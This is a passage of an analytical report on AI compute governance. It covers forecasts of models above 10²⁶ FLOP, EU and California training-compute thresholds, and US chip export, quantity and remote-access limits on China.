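| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI used total compute only to check its forecast. It added up the electricity that all the projected runs would need, found that its initial median and aggressive scenarios needed too much, and cut the spending in both. The final median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts in 2030, around half of what Epoch AI expects all AI data centers to use. The final aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI considers plausible but unlikely.

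The sensitivity tests help explain why better stock estimates would barely improve such a forecast. Its results depend most consistently on how many models there are and how compute is distributed among them. Using the distribution from a different year can change the count by a factor of two. Chip efficiency and the length of training runs hardly matter.

Public data are still too thin to judge the forecast. In the median scenario, about 10 models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026. Epoch AI's list has two by mid-2025, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's more recent summary still lists Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run. If frontier training had kept growing fivefold a year, a run one year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Growth may have slowed, but secrecy more likely explains why no such run is known,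 since developers have had far more compute to work with and rarely publish how they use it.

Even counts of existing models disagree. Brookings's explanation of SB 53 said that no current model met California's 10²⁶ threshold and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above the current generation. That is wrong if Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 is anywhere near correct. Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10²⁵, each at most a factor of ten short of California's threshold, and another 22 that it thought were probably below 10²⁵ but couldn't rule out. The true count of models above 10²⁵ in mid-2025 could therefore have been as high as 55, even if all 33 were counted correctly.

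Some of the 33 models could also have been counted by mistake. When developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI often estimated training compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. A model estimated at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, such as Claude 3 Opus, could easily be just under the threshold.

Counts of models and counts of companies also give different impressions of a regulator's workload. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the EU's AI Act, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumes 5 to 15 providers, but hundreds of models may soon exceed 10²⁵. Both could be right, since the 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers.

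### Moving the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ because the lower figure would capture too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would use compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If a developer's training runs grow fivefold a year, a tenfold higher threshold delays the crossing by about 17 months. Moving from one end of the interval for China's stock to the other shifts the crossing by less than that at either of the growth rates used above.

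They also suggest tying the threshold to the frontier, such as by setting it at a tenth of the largest known run. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold in mid-2025 would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six of the 33 models have estimates above that, and eight more have no numerical estimate, so between 6 and 14 would have qualified. The rule would stay selective as training runs grow, but it depends on regulators knowing about the largest run. If they still used Grok 4 as the reference after developers had secretly reached 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be too low and catch too many models.

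The Commission's priorities for 2026 include a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one and tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ within months.

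### Which disagreements matter for which rule

| Rule | Most important disagreement | Least important |
|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | How developers divide their compute among runs | The national total |
| Limit on chip performance | Which measure of speed to use | The national total |
| Limit on quantity | Whose chips count, and in what unit | How developers use the chips |
| Limit on remote access | How much capacity Chinese companies rent | Chinese chip production |

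Regulators applying training-compute thresholds would learn more from a list of large clusters and their users than from a better estimate of the national total. Erben and colleagues suggest keeping a database of clusters, since a company that controls a large one could carry out an undeclared training run. Forecasters could use the same records to replace their guess about how much compute goes into one run, which has the widest range of any input to the forecast.

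Quantity limits are the most sensitive to definitions and units. The Diffusion Rule's cap of 790 million TPP would have allowed about 14,600 of Nvidia's B300s. Those chips equal 37,000 H100e at 8 bits, but they would match about 100,000 H100s on a model that runs well at 4 bits. Counts by owner and by location can differ as much, as with the H200 licenses that kept most of the chips outside mainland China.

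After definitions and units, smuggling is the biggest problem for a quantity limit. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in 2026 came to about 94,000 H200s, while Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling in 2025 was 480,000 H100e. If that estimate is roughly right, halving the licensed quantity would change China's total very little.

A small quota can also be enough for a very large training run if one developer holds all of it. A license for 100,000 H200s is only 3.5% of ChinaTalk's total for China, but those chips could do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

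Rented capacity matters most for the US rule on remote access. ChinaTalk's range of estimates implies that ending every rental at the end of 2025 would have removed between a quarter and half of the compute Chinese companies could use. The remaining chips would still have been enough for many 10²⁶ runs, so the rule can slow Chinese developers but can't by itself keep them below that threshold.

The remote-access rule fits the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP well. A developer renting just under the licensing limit of about 760 H100s would need almost 13 months to reach that threshold at 40% utilization, so the exemption allows small projects but not a model of that size on a normal schedule.

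### Is training compute still worth measuring?

Critics argue that training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. Ansari points out that developers can improve results after training by letting a model reason for longer, sampling many answers or giving it tools and memory. In the paper's hypothetical example, a capability that would normally need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the developer used enough compute for inference, which would put the model well below every threshold discussed here. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also cites distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

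Reinforcement learning is a weaker objection than inference because regulators can count it. SB 53 explicitly includes it, and the EU Act's recitals cover activities meant to improve a model before deployment. Erben and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 used about 20% of its compute after the initial training. Adding that to the initial run raises the total by a quarter, which would make a model cross a threshold less than two months earlier if compute grows fivefold a year. The effect will be larger if later models spend more compute on reinforcement learning, but a full count would still include it. It is harder to decide what to count when, for instance, one model generates training data for another.

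Inference compute falls outside every threshold Ansari examined. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a combined measure:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The weights a and b determine how easily one kind of compute can replace the other. With equal weights, a developer could cut training tenfold and make up for it with ten times as much inference. If training had twice the weight of inference, the same cut would require a hundred times as much. Nobody has established the right weights, and they probably differ between tasks. A regulator also can't know before release how much inference customers will buy, whereas a developer has to plan a large training run in advance.

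Erben and colleagues argue that the existing thresholds are worth keeping as a first filter because training compute can be measured before deployment, outsiders can check it, and it singles out developers with a lot of money. They accept that its link with capability has weakened, but think the alternatives are worse. Ansari also considers thresholds useful for initial screening. The EU's threshold doesn't have to catch every model that poses a systemic risk, because the Commission can also designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP.

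More efficient training methods are a bigger problem for any fixed threshold. Epoch AI cites estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁵ in about 17 months at the fast rate and in nearly four years at the slow one. That gap of about two and a half years is more than twice the shift caused by China's stock. California's legislators anticipated the problem. The findings in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

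The growth of inference makes national stock estimates more useful, even as it weakens the thresholds. The largest training run needs only a small part of a country's chips, but the number of users or AI agents a country can serve depends on all the chips it can devote to inference. With similar chips and the same share used for inference, a country with 4.8 million H100e can run 2.7 times as many copies of a model as one with 1.8 million. Estimates of how many copies China can run therefore differ by the same factor as estimates of its total stock, and they also depend on whether chips are compared by arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth.
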